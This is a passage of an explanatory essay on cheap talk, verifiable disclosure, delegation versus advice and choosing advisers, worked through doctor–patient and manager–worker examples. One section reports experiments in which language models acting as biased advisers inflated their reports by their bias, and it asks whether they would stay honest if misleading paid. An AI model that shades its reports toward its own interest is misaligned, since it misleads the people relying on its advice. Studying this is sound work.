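Given the same power, the doctor would promise to reveal the exact dose, because her average loss is *b*² plus the patient's whatever rule she commits to. His loss would then fall from 0.0159 to 0 and hers from 0.0184 to 0.0025. She wants the dose to rise and fall with the patient's needs, whereas the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. Whether an adviser's commitment to a disclosure rule is good for the decision-maker therefore depends on whether the decision the adviser wants varies with the facts.

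Such commitments are hard to make. A law forces the prosecutor to report bad results, but most advisers can distort or leave out what they have found. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) argues that this often makes cheap talk the more realistic model. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of language models that give advice, because they send their messages after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify.

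### Evidence the decision-maker can check

Suppose the doctor has a lab report that states the best dose. She can show it or withhold it, but she cannot forge it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such verifiable evidence to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom.

Say she shows the report only if the best dose is above 0.5. When she shows nothing, the patient infers that the best dose is between 0 and 0.5, so he takes 0.25. But if the best dose is 0.4, she would rather show the report, because 0.4 is closer than 0.25 to the 0.45 she wants. The same is true of every report above 0.25. Once she shows those too, he takes 0.125 when she shows nothing, so she also wants to show every report above 0.125. This continues until she shows everything.

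A sceptical patient can skip these steps by taking a dose of 0 whenever she shows him nothing. She then shows every report, and he gets exactly the right dose without having to ask. Similarly, if the prosecutor had proof whenever a defendant was guilty, the judge could acquit whenever the prosecutor produced none, and every verdict would be correct.

The argument fails if the patient cannot tell whether the doctor has a report. Suppose she has one only half the time. Silence may now mean that she has no report, so a dose of 0 would be a bad response to it. With a bias of 0.05, he takes 0.495 when she shows nothing, and she hides reports between 0.395 and 0.495. She still shows a report of 0.3, because a dose of 0.495 would be too high even for her. With a bias of 0.25, she hides every report below about 0.41. This is still better for him than cheap talk, from which he learns nothing at that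 bias.

Disclosure can break down for other reasons too:

- The patient may not know whether she prefers high doses or low ones, so he doesn't know which reports to suspect her of hiding.
- Showing the evidence may be expensive, in which case she stays silent when the report would change the dose only a little.
- The patient may not be sceptical enough. If he treats silence as no news and takes 0.5, she can hide reports between 0.4 and 0.5.

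### What people do in the laboratory

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports a laboratory test of the Crawford–Sobel model on people. As the theory predicts, senders passed on less information when their preferences were further from the receivers'. Average payoffs were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But senders revealed more about the state than they would in that equilibrium, and receivers relied more on their messages, a pattern Cai and Wang call overcommunication.

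They analyse it using two models of bounded rationality. The first sorts players by how many steps ahead they think. If the best dose is 0.40, a doctor who doesn't think strategically reports 0.40. A doctor who expects the patient to believe her reports 0.45, and one who expects the patient to subtract 0.05 reports 0.50. As long as doctors stop after a few steps, their reports still rise and fall with the best dose, and a patient who guesses how many steps ahead the doctor thought can learn a lot. The second model treats players as partly rational.

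Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated a later experiment of this kind with Taiwanese subjects. Each subject played a version with five possible states and a simplified one with three. Subjects again revealed more information than the equilibrium predicts, and Hsieh and Wang could again sort them by how many steps of reasoning they used.

Overcommunication may not last in every setting. Blume, Lai and Lim describe one experiment in which senders kept identifying themselves successfully even though this was not an equilibrium. In Minozzi and Woon's experiment (*Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, 2016), however, exaggeration grew over time and communication broke down. The receiver faced two competing senders whose preferences were unknown, so it is unclear whether experience alone would have the same effect on a single adviser with a known bias.

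*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that some receivers put too much weight on biased messages and others discount them too heavily. The patient in the model knows the bias and corrects for it exactly, so he makes neither mistake.

Even people with identical interests need a shared language before advice can work. In one experiment described in Blume, Lai and Lim's survey, six senders and six receivers played 20 rounds with changing partners. There were two states, and the only messages were "A" and "B", which had no agreed meaning. Everyone could see how senders had used the messages in earlier rounds. Receivers chose correctly 48% of the time in the first round, no better than guessing, and 95% of the time in the last. In another study with three states and no such history, only three of ten groups developed a complete code.

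### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the doctor in the uniform example. Each time, a model was given the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and sent one short message. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and the models sent 39,569 messages in total. In place of a patient, a statistical procedure learned which states the messages went with and chose the action accordingly.

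The models usually reported the state plus their bias, and 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum when the bias was 0.01. Messages score 0 if they carry no information about the state and 1 if they reveal it fully. With a bias of 0.12, the models averaged about 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. These averages leave out one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to be honest rather than to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

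This exaggeration is very transparent, because a patient who knows the bias can subtract it and get exactly the right dose. But if he takes the report literally, he gets the dose the adviser wanted and loses *b*², so the models' behaviour is harmless only if people correct for it.

Some of the models may also be able to give more strategic advice. When told how many ranges the equilibrium has, the four models that reason before they answer gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. Some of the correct answers could come from memory, since the formula is standard and was probably in the training data.

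To check whether the models were working out the ranges, Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave them a number of ranges higher than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored that number and gave a range from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2% of its messages and mostly sent labels such as "Interval 9", so it may only have been following instructions.

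An early version of the analysis parsed "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made GPT-5.5 look much vaguer than it was. The researchers then checked the wording of the messages directly.

We can't conclude from this that the models are honest under temptation. The statistical patient had already learned to remove their bias, so vagueness could only hurt them. When the prompt gave the correct number of ranges, the models' own losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness helped them. Finding out would require a patient who can be misled, such as a person who knows that the adviser is biased but not by how much.

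## When values differ, is it better to delegate or to listen?

If the doctor wants every dose 0.05 above the best one and the patient asks for her advice, he loses 0.0159 on average. If he lets her choose the dose instead, she overshoots by 0.05 every time and he loses 0.05², or 0.0025, less than a sixth as much.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that, in a wide range of cases, a decision-maker who knows the other party's bias does better by delegating the decision than by asking for advice, as long as the bias is small relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty.

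### Why handing over the decision beats asking

If a patient lets his doctor decide, she uses everything she knows, and his only loss comes from her bias. If he asks for her advice and decides himself, he can correct for the bias, but she expects the correction and her advice becomes vague. He then loses a lot of information to avoid a decision that would have gone only slightly further than he wanted.

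In the uniform example, the average loss from advice with *N* messages is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

The first term is what he would lose if the messages divided the scale into equal ranges, and the second is the extra loss because the ranges are unequal. With two or more messages, the second term alone is at least *b*², which is all he loses by delegating. So whenever he could learn anything from her advice, he does better to let her decide.

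Her advice becomes worthless when her bias, *b*, reaches 0.25, but full delegation still beats deciding alone until *b*² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.289. Between those two values, he should delegate the whole decision to her, even though he would ignore her advice.

Delegation has its largest proportional advantage over advice when the bias is small. The loss from advice is then roughly *b*/3, so halving the bias roughly halves the loss from advice but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter. At a bias of 0.01, the loss is about 0.0033 with advice and 0.0001 with delegation. The doctor also prefers delegation, since she gets exactly the dose she wants.

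Whether to delegate depends on the patient's uncertainty as much as on the doctor's bias. Suppose the patient already knows that the best dose lies between 0.4 and 0.5. If he takes 0.45, he loses only 0.0008 on average, so he should not let a doctor with the same bias of 0.05 decide, because she now knows little that he doesn't.

### Putting a cap on the dose

The patient can also let the doctor choose any dose up to a cap *c*. She takes the dose she wants if the cap allows it, and otherwise she takes *c*. The cap therefore binds when the best dose is above *c* − *b*. In those cases the best dose is, on average, halfway between *c* − *b* and 1, and the patient wants the cap to equal that average:

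*c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2, so *c* = 1 − *b*

With a bias of 0.05, the best cap is 0.95. It binds when the best dose is between 0.90 and 1.

With probability 1 − 2*b* the cap does not bind, and he loses *b*² as before. When the cap binds, he gets the middle of a range of length 2*b*, so he loses (2*b*)²/12, or *b*²/3. His average loss is

(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3

| Bias | No advice | Best advice | Full delegation | Best cap | Delegation with that cap |
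| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.80 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.70 | 0.0540 |

The cap hardly matters when the bias is 0.05. When the bias is 0.3, full delegation is worse than ignoring the doctor, but delegation with a cap still removes about a third of the patient's loss. As the bias grows, the best cap falls and the doctor has less discretion. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5 and the doctor always chooses it, so the patient would do just as well taking 0.5 without her.

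A more complicated rule would not do better. A minimum dose would not help, because the doctor already goes too high. Forbidding doses in the middle would not help either. If he rules out everything between 0.4 and 0.6, a doctor who wants 0.45 takes 0.4 and one who wants 0.55 takes 0.6. These changes cancel out, so she still overshoots by *b* on average, and the doses are less accurate. Bengt Holmström, who began the study of such limits in 1977, proved that a single unbroken range of permitted actions is best in this example.

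### What carries over to other conflicts

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, work out the best set of permitted actions for a much wider class of preferences, when the decision-maker cannot tie the delegate's pay to the delegate's actions. A single range of actions is still best if the two parties' preferences are close enough.

Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano found in 1991 that letting an agent choose freely can be worse than limiting her options if her bias changes a lot with the state. For example, a timid doctor might adjust the dose only a fifth as much as she should. When the best dose is 0.9 she wants 0.58, and when it is 0.1 she wants 0.42. If the patient lets her choose any dose, he loses 0.053 on average. If he permits only 0.25 and 0.75, she can't choose a dose near the middle, and his average loss falls to 0.021.

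Whatever form the conflict takes, the patient can get the same outcome as he would from advice by permitting only the doses he would take after hearing it. With a bias of 0.05, he could permit only 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733, and the doctor would choose among them exactly as she chooses among her three messages. The best set of permitted doses is therefore at least as good for him as advice, provided he responds to each message with one definite dose.

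Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, study a game in which that condition matters. A worker knows which of four situations has occurred, and a manager wants to pick the right project. The table shows the payoffs for one version of the game, with the manager's first and the worker's second.

| Situation | Chance | Project A | Project B | Project C |
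| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 40% | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The manager and the worker agree on the best project in the first three situations. In the fourth, the manager wants A, the worker wants C, and B is a compromise. On average, the manager gets 64 if he always picks A, 60 if he lets the worker choose freely, and 70 if he lets the worker choose but forbids C.

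Advice can give the manager about 75. In that equilibrium, the worker is honest in the first three situations. In the fourth, she sometimes claims it is the second, which gets her the compromise, B, and sometimes claims it is the third. When the manager hears "third", he picks C seven times in eleven and A the other four. The risk of getting A makes the worker willing to settle for B some of the time. A list of permitted projects cannot reproduce this, because the worker knows the situation and takes her favourite from the list.

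Dessein's comparison assumes that the decision-maker knows the size and direction of the bias. Here only the worker knows whether there is a conflict, so either delegation or advice can be better. Advice can also be better if the decision-maker has relevant information of his own, which a delegate would not use, or if the adviser sees only part of what matters.

For a yes-or-no choice, delegation may add nothing. A decision-maker who would follow the adviser's recommendation, whether "accept" or "reject", gets the same result by listening as by delegating, because there is no middle option he could choose to correct for the adviser's bias.

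*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that a principal's payoff from delegating can fall when the agent becomes better informed. For example, suppose a patient wants an operation only if its chance of success is at least 50%, while the surgeon is willing to operate at 30%. The average chance for patients like him is 25%. A surgeon who knows only this average will not operate. If she has a test that sorts patients into a 15% group and a 35% group, she will operate on the second group, even though those patients would not want it. In the paper's model, a principal who delegates only when doing so benefits them never loses from the agent's extra information. Likewise, the patient can refuse the operation.

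### How the power to overrule discourages effort

So far the delegate has known the state from the start. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, ask what happens when she has to work to find it out. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who approves every proposal because he has no time to check any has formal authority, but his staff have real authority.

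In one model, a manager and an employee can each investigate a set of projects that look identical at first. Some projects would do serious harm, so neither will pick one at random. If the manager learns that he prefers another project, he overrules the employee. If he learns nothing, he approves her proposal, because it is probably good for him too.

In a simplified numerical example of the problem, a manager and an engineer each have a favourite project, worth 1 to that person. There is an 80% chance that they have the same favourite. If they don't, each one's favourite is worth 0 to the other. The manager finds out which projects are good 60% of the time. The engineer can find out for certain, but the work reduces her payoff by 0.45.

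- If the manager keeps the right to decide, her work matters only in the 40% of cases where he has learned nothing. It gains her 0.40, which is less than 0.45, so she doesn't bother. The manager gets 0.60.
- If she has the right to decide, she gets her favourite for certain by doing the work. Without it she would have to rely on his suggestion, which is worth 0.48 to her on average. The work gains her 0.52, so she does it. The manager gets 0.80.

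He would get 0.92 if he kept the right to decide and she still did the work, but then she would have no reason to do it. He delegates to give her a reason, which means accepting her favourite even when he knows of a better option.

Making the manager busier would also motivate her. If he had only a 50% chance of finding out which projects are good, her work would gain her 0.50 even without the right to decide, so she would do it. He would then get 0.90, more than he would get by delegating or by having more time. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations always overload their managers. Urgent deadlines have a similar effect, as does splitting control among several superiors who must all agree before they intervene.

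The argument for delegating is weaker if the decision-maker already knows a lot. A manager who knew the good projects 90% of the time would get at least 0.90 by keeping the decision. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to keep control of the activities they know best from experience, and to delegate decisions that matter more to the employee than to the firm.

The right to decide also affects what people tell each other. Suppose the employee has information that would make the manager's own investigation easier. If the employee holds the right to decide, she shares the information willingly, because the manager may find a good project when she has found nothing. If the manager holds the right, sharing also makes him more likely to overrule her, so she keeps the information to herself unless their interests are close enough.

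More supervision still makes the agent behave better when both parties know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. But it discourages her when her job is to discover what to do and the supervisor may reject what she finds.

Delegation can also reduce her effort if she already knows of an option that suits her but harms the manager, because she can then choose it without investigating anything. Aghion and Tirole suggest ruling out that option beforehand, or keeping a veto over it if the parties can recognise it only later. This again limits her discretion, here to get her to investigate.

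It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI systems. An employee skips the investigation because the work is a burden to her and she may not get her way. An AI delegate may investigate just as thoroughly even if someone can overrule it, in which case keeping the right to decide does not have this disadvantage.

### Why the decision-maker must keep his word

Suppose the patient has delegated, and the doctor chooses 0.45. The patient can now work out that the best dose is 0.40, and he would rather take that. If the doctor expects him to switch, her choice of dose becomes a message, and they are back to cheap talk. Delegation beats advice only if the patient cannot or will not change the dose afterwards.

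He has no such temptation when the cap binds. If the doctor chooses the cap of 0.95, he learns only that the best dose is between 0.90 and 1, and with that information he would pick 0.95 himself.

The manager in the four-situation game has the same problem. Suppose the chance of a conflict is 25% and the other three situations are equally likely. Letting the worker choose freely earns him 72.5 on average, more than forbidding C would, even though she will pick C in both the third and fourth situations. But if he only listens, and learns from her message that it is one of those two, he prefers A, because he would get 30 from A for every 27.5 from C. So he would promise in advance to accept C, but would not choose it himself after hearing her message.

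Dessein found that keeping a veto over a delegate's choices usually makes a decision-maker worse off unless their conflict of interest is extreme. The decision-maker would use the veto only against bad choices, but a delegate who expects it has a reason to shape her proposals to avoid it, which makes them less informative.

His promise is believable if a contract, a company's charter or a law gives the delegate a right that he cannot take back. He can also make it believable by arranging to lose something if he intervenes. Aghion and Tirole describe managers who let an employee start a project without approval and can stop it later only at a large loss. Such a manager intervenes when a project is very bad for him but not when it is second best, so the employee keeps some of her motive to investigate.

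Reputation can also deter a decision-maker from overruling advisers. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study a decision-maker who faces a series of biased advisers, each for only one decision. He can overrule any of them, but later advisers would then stop trusting him.

In the uniform example with a bias of 0.2, correcting the doctor once reduces the patient's loss by 0.04. If future doctors respond by giving him only cheap talk, he loses an extra 0.0208 on every later decision. He should therefore not correct the doctor if he expects at least two more decisions and nobody knows which will be the last. With a bias of 0.05, one expected later decision is more than enough. Alonso and Matouschek find that for small biases the best arrangement of this kind has a cap, as it does when the promise is binding.

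The decision-maker needs to make this promise because he knows the adviser's bias and would like to correct for it. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) prove in *Robust Trust* that when he does not know whether she shares his values at all, the most cautious way to use her advice requires no promise.

If the delegate cannot be trusted with the whole decision and a cap cannot be enforced, a third person may help. Dessein identifies cases in which the decision-maker does best to hand control to an intermediary. Suppose a doctor has a bias of 0.3, which makes her advice worthless to the patient. A nurse with a bias of 0.15 is close enough to the doctor to get useful advice from her. If the nurse listens to the doctor and sets the dose, the patient loses about 0.066, compared with 0.083 if he decides alone and 0.090 if the doctor decides. A cap on the doctor's choice would reduce his loss further, to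 0.054.

### Do people delegate when they should?

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested the Aghion–Tirole model with people. A principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose a project or give it to an agent. Neither knew the projects' payoffs at first, but each could spend effort to find them out. Without that information, both earned only a small fixed amount. The principal should delegate when the agent's favourite project also pays the principal well.

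Principals often kept the right to choose even when they would have earned more by delegating. Whoever held that right put in more effort than was worthwhile, and many subordinates put in less than would have been profitable for them. Fehr and colleagues infer that people value authority for reasons other than money.

Regret could explain the same pattern. Someone in charge may try too hard because he would blame himself if he failed to find the good project. A subordinate may work less because she hates seeing her work thrown away. Both reactions make delegating more attractive financially, because a principal who keeps control is left with an idle subordinate. But the principal may also dread watching someone else make a bad choice.

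Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof removed effort as a factor by ensuring that workers always knew the situation. Their 466 subjects played the four-situation game at the University of Amsterdam. Managers could either listen to a message, or delegate and forbid some of the projects. Everyone practised each method for 20 rounds before the managers chose between them.

| Chance of conflict | Projects permitted when managers had to delegate | Kept the decision when free to choose | Delegated without limits when free to choose |
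| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2.6 of 3 | 63% | 29% |
| 40% | 1.9 of 3 | 65% | 3% |
| 60% | 1.7 of 3 | 71% | 1% |

Managers set limits much as the theory recommends, permitting fewer projects when conflict was more likely. When the experimenters did not let managers set limits, far fewer delegated (15% when the chance of conflict was 40%, and 6% when it was 60%). The experimenters ran the 25% and 60% versions in separate waves with somewhat different procedures, so comparing those two rows is less reliable than comparing neighbouring rows.

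Limiting workers' choices did not cause much resentment. In the third situation, forbidding C hurts both parties, and a resentful worker could punish the manager by choosing A over B, but workers did so in only 3% to 10% of cases. Workers were not especially generous either. When their interests conflicted with the manager's and they could choose freely, about three quarters or more took C, which left the manager with 10 points.

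Most managers preferred to listen, which was not obviously a mistake. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed, but lied in most conflicts. Listening earned managers significantly more than delegating when the chance of conflict was 40%, but not significantly more or less at 25% or 60%. At 60%, both methods earned them less than always picking A would have.

Managers who had earned more from delegating during the practice rounds were also more likely to delegate later, so the preference for listening was at least partly a response to results. That preference is harder to defend in this way in an earlier experiment by Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim, which Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof describe. In one game, delegation should have paid better than listening, but many managers still kept the decision. Lai and Lim attribute this to managers expecting workers to be less strategic,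 and so more informative, than the theory assumes.

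## Is it better to pick a like-minded adviser or a more able one?

If the patient can choose between doctors, then under the ally principle he should choose the one whose values are closest to his. Political scientists use the same name for the related claim that voters and legislators should give more authority to officials who share their preferences.

The uniform example supports the principle. If the doctor has a smaller bias, her advice can be more precise, she overshoots by less when she chooses the dose, and the patient can set a higher cap. But every doctor in that example knows the exact dose. A delegate who is unsure picks her best estimate plus her bias, so the patient's average loss is

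remaining variance + *b*²

where the remaining variance measures how uncertain she still is about the best dose.

Suppose one doctor shares the patient's values but can tell only whether the best dose is in the upper or lower half of the scale. If she decides, the patient loses 0.021 on average. Another doctor knows the exact dose but has a bias of 0.05, and if she decides, he loses 0.0025. He should prefer the second doctor unless her bias is above about 0.144. The ally principle is therefore safest when applied to equally able candidates. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, credit an earlier analysis by Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz with the point that the principle can fail when competence differs.

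### A loyal friend and a biased expert

Choosing advisers is more complicated than choosing a delegate, because hearing from one adviser can make another less honest. Park and Squintani study a leader who can consult a like-minded but less informed adviser, a more biased but better informed one, or both.

In a hypothetical example, a minister decides what share of a region's households to enrol in a programme. The right share is the share that would benefit, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The minister, a friend and an expert have each visited one household, picked at random, to see whether it would benefit. The friend wants almost the same enrolment as the minister but misjudges the household he visits one time in ten. The expert makes no mistakes but wants a higher enrolment than the minister does. All reports are cheap talk, meaning that they can't be verified and lying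 carries no penalty.

Suppose the expert wants enrolment to be 0.115 higher than the minister does, and his household would not benefit. If the minister consults only him, a false report raises her choice by 0.25. That leaves it 0.135 above what he wants, whereas the truth leaves it 0.115 below, so he tells the truth. If she also listens to the friend, she gives the expert's report less weight, and a false one raises her choice by only about 0.22. He then lies, because her choice ends up about 0.105 above what he wants, which is closer than the 0.115 gap the truth would leave.

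With a bias of 0.05 for the friend, Park and Squintani's conditions work out as follows.

| Expert's bias | Whom the minister should consult | Her average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 to 0.110 | Both | 0.037 |
| 0.110 to 0.125 | Only the expert | 0.042 |
| Above 0.125 | Only the friend | 0.047 |

She would lose 0.056 if she relied on her own visit alone. When the expert's bias passes 0.110, she drops the friend to keep the expert honest, although the friend hasn't changed. She takes the friend back once the expert would lie even without him there.

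Park and Squintani infer that a new leader whose views differ from her predecessor's should rely on the experienced advisers she inherits and not mix them with inexperienced loyalists. They cite Barack Obama, who kept George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, and Boris Johnson, who gave a leading role to the campaign strategist Dominic Cummings. These cases fit the recommendation but are weak evidence for the mechanism, since experts may fall silent around a loyalist for many reasons. The model also assumes that advisers don't care about a reputation for honesty. Park and Squintani acknowledge that the result may change if advisers do care, because the leader could check one report against another.

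The minister can also let someone else consult and decide. In this model she never picks the expert to do this, because he would learn no more by consulting someone than she would. But she may pick the friend if his views lie between hers and the expert's. For example, the friend might have a bias of 0.04 and the expert a bias of 0.14 in the same direction. The expert would lie to the minister, but he tells the friend the truth because their biases differ by only 0.10. The minister's average loss is 0.038 if the friend decides, compared with 0.047 if she consults the friend and decides herself.

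### When to hand over every decision

Herrmann and colleagues compare candidates on their values, the accuracy of their beliefs and their reach (the situations and options open to them). They first ask when a decision-maker should be willing to delegate a decision, no matter which decision it is. Total trust is enough if the candidate shares the decision-maker's values, but if their values may differ, the decision-maker needs something close to complete agreement.

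Call the delegate's beliefs and values together her profile. Herrmann and colleagues prove that universal delegation is rational if and only if the decision-maker would come to agree with the delegate on learning her profile, whichever of the possible profiles she turns out to have. That is, whenever he would then strictly prefer one action to another, so would she. The theorem assumes that both maximise expected utility, that both face the same decisions, and that there are finitely many possible states. It also needs four more specific assumptions:

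- The delegate is certain of her own beliefs and values.
- The possible decisions include mixtures of any two actions, such as "operate if the scan is clear, and otherwise prescribe the drug".
- A delegate who is indifferent between two actions might take either.
- At least two outcomes can be guaranteed, and the decision-maker prefers one to the other.

A single disagreement is enough to rule out universal delegation. Suppose that the patient would prefer drug A if he learned the doctor's profile, while she prefers drug B. Consider two plans that differ only if she has this profile, in which case the first prescribes A and the second prescribes B. A doctor with this profile knows that she has it, so she picks the second plan. The patient would do better by picking the first plan himself, so he should not delegate this choice.

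The argument depends on the doctor knowing her own profile. The modest expert described earlier lacks this knowledge, and a decision-maker can rationally let her make every decision even though he would disagree with some of her bets. So the theorem is strict partly because it assumes self-knowledge.

### When to hand over particular decisions

A decision-maker who delegates only some kinds of decision can accept more disagreement with the person he delegates to. Suppose a surgeon knows more than her patient and shares his values, except that she gets an extra 5 points of utility from operating, on his scale from 0 to 100. He can safely let her choose whenever the two options differ by more than 5 points for him, because she will then make the choice he would make with her knowledge. But if operating is 3 points worse for him than not operating, she will still operate.

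A principal often has to choose a delegate before he knows which decisions will come up. He should then compare his average payoff from the delegate's choices in the situations she would face with his average payoff from his own choices in the situations he would face.

Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which Alice considers delegating to Bob. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice gets that amount if she opens the box and 0 if she doesn't. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she would open it.

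Bob can first look into another box and learn one of the values that Alice's box does not contain. But his payoff from opening her box is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than hers.

- If it is 4 higher, he always opens the box, so Alice gets 2 on average.
- If it is 3 lower, he opens the box only when he has seen the −5 elsewhere. She never loses 5, but she misses half of the 3s and half of the 8s, so she gets 11/6, or about 1.83.

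Delegating is therefore worth 23/12 to her, or about 1.92, and she should open the box herself. If Bob shared her values, he would leave the box closed only after seeing the 8, and she would get 2.33. His information is worth 0.33 to her, but their difference in values lowers her payoff by 0.42.

### A problem with the score

Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a score of losses minus gains, where lower is better. They give Bob's total gains as 32/12, but the gains in their table add up to 43/12. Their definition counts only gains from opened boxes, which would make the total 33/12. Alice's own score is still better than Bob's with either corrected figure.

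A more serious problem is that the definition counts a missed gain as a loss. Taking a gain of $100 instead of missing it therefore improves the score by 200, while avoiding a loss of $100 improves it by only 100. Because gains from accepted gambles get double weight, the score can favour a delegate who leaves the decision-maker worse off.

This happens in their second example. The box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she leaves it closed and gets 0. Bob can again rule out one value, but he values gains and losses by their square roots, so he counts a $400 loss as 20 and a $100 gain as 10. He charges a fixed fee of $50. Herrmann and colleagues recommend delegating, but Alice's average payoffs are as follows.

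| Bob's fee | Alice's average payoff if she delegates |
| --- | --- |
| None | $22.92 |
| $50 only when he opens the box | −$2.08 |
| $50 every time | −$27.08 |

With a fixed fee she should decline. One of the paper's two scores for Bob leaves out the fee, and the other deducts it only when he opens the box. But even in that case the score as defined would favour delegating, because it gives gains double weight.

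Alice should therefore compare expected payoffs directly instead of using the score. The theorems are unaffected because they do not use the score. A misaligned delegate can still be worth hiring, since Alice gains from Bob's help at any fixed fee below $22.92.

In the third example, which is about reach, Alice faces one of three boxes at random and gets 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values but faces one of five boxes, including two that are always worth opening, and would get her 1.90. She would gain from hiring him even if he charged 1.20. If the worst option he could reach were better for her than the best of her own, she would gain even if he tried to harm her. But a delegate with greater reach may also have far more harmful options than she does.

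If similar decisions recur, she can find out by trial and error whether she does better by delegating. Herrmann and colleagues report preliminary simulations in which a standard learning algorithm moves towards the better choice, but they warn that trial and error is less useful when a single decision can do great damage.

### When disagreement motivates research

A like-minded adviser may have little reason to find anything out. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who must spend effort to look for evidence, which she can then show or withhold but cannot forge. She may want exactly what the decision-maker wants but have different beliefs about what is likely to be true.

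Suppose a manager has to order stock. He expects demand of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and his loss is the square of the difference between the order and demand. An analyst can do research to find out the exact demand. If she finds nothing, he orders 100. The table gives each kind of analyst's expected losses, calculated with her own beliefs.

| Analyst | Loss without research | Loss if research reveals demand | Gain from research |
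| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like-minded | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Expects demand of 120 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Wants 20 more than demand | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Expects 120 and wants 20 more than demand | 1,700 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Expects 80 and wants 20 more than demand | 100 | 400 | −300 |

The analyst who expects 120 thinks the manager is about to make a mistake that evidence would correct, so she has five times as much reason to look for that evidence. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive. An analyst who only wants larger orders doesn't have it, because she expects the evidence to leave the manager's order at 100 on average. If she also expects high demand, the differences in preference and belief reinforce each other, but if she expects low demand, she would rather the manager didn't learn what demand will be.

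When evidence is imperfect, an analyst who disagrees with the manager may want to hide it. Suppose he initially expects demand of 100 and she expects 120. A survey as reliable as each of their forecasts then points to 90. The survey would lead him to cut his order to 95, while she would now want 105. If he still orders 100 when he sees no survey, she prefers to hide it because 100 is closer to the order she wants.

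A manager who suspects this orders less than 100 when she shows him nothing. His suspicion gives her another reason to do the research, because evidence of high demand would dispel it. Che and Kartik find that a decision-maker with a wide choice of equally able advisers should pick one who disagrees at least slightly. An adviser whose opinion differs very slightly hides almost nothing, and her extra effort outweighs the loss from what she hides, though this need not hold when the very small difference is in values.

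The decision-maker also has to keep the right to decide. If the analyst who expects 120 could place the order herself, she would order 120 without any research and expect to lose only 100. She would have no more reason to investigate than a like-minded analyst. In the Aghion–Tirole example, by contrast, the right to decide gave the engineer a reason to work, because the manager could otherwise overrule her. Keeping the right to decide motivates the adviser if the decision-maker accepts whatever the evidence implies, but delegating may motivate her more if he would still prefer his own project after seeing the evidence.

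*Optimally Biased Expertise* gives a different reason to choose someone with other beliefs: undecided people learn more. Suppose a president and an expert both want to pick the better of two policies. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the president is 70% confident that the first policy is better. The expert can find out which policy is right, but doing so reduces the expert's payoff by 0.4 and the president's by nothing.

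An expert who is also 70% confident in the first policy would gain only 0.3 from learning which policy is right, so she picks the first without checking. An expert who thinks each policy is equally likely to be right would gain 0.5, so she checks and picks the right one. By the president's own beliefs, delegating to the undecided expert raises the chance of the right policy from 70% to 100%.

In the paper's full model, the expert can also choose what to learn about, and she concentrates on the possibility she thinks more likely. A completely undecided expert then pays too much attention, in the president's view, to the less likely one. If the president's confidence is *p*, the best expert has a confidence of

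√*p* / (√*p* + √(1 − *p*))

For *p* = 0.7, this is about 0.60, and for *p* = 0.9 it is 0.75. The president should therefore pick someone who leans the same way but less strongly. An expert who leans clearly the other way can be worse than no expert.

In this model, unlike Che and Kartik's, it makes no difference whether the expert decides or recommends, and a difference in values can motivate her just as well as a difference in beliefs. The results differ because Che and Kartik's adviser can choose only how hard to look for evidence, not what to look for. The paper suggests that if she could choose both, disagreement would probably lead her to gather different evidence rather than more of it.

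Both models also assume that the decision-maker doesn't do or pay for the research. A president who pays for the expert's time would have less reason to prefer an expert who investigates more.

### A tougher delegate as a commitment

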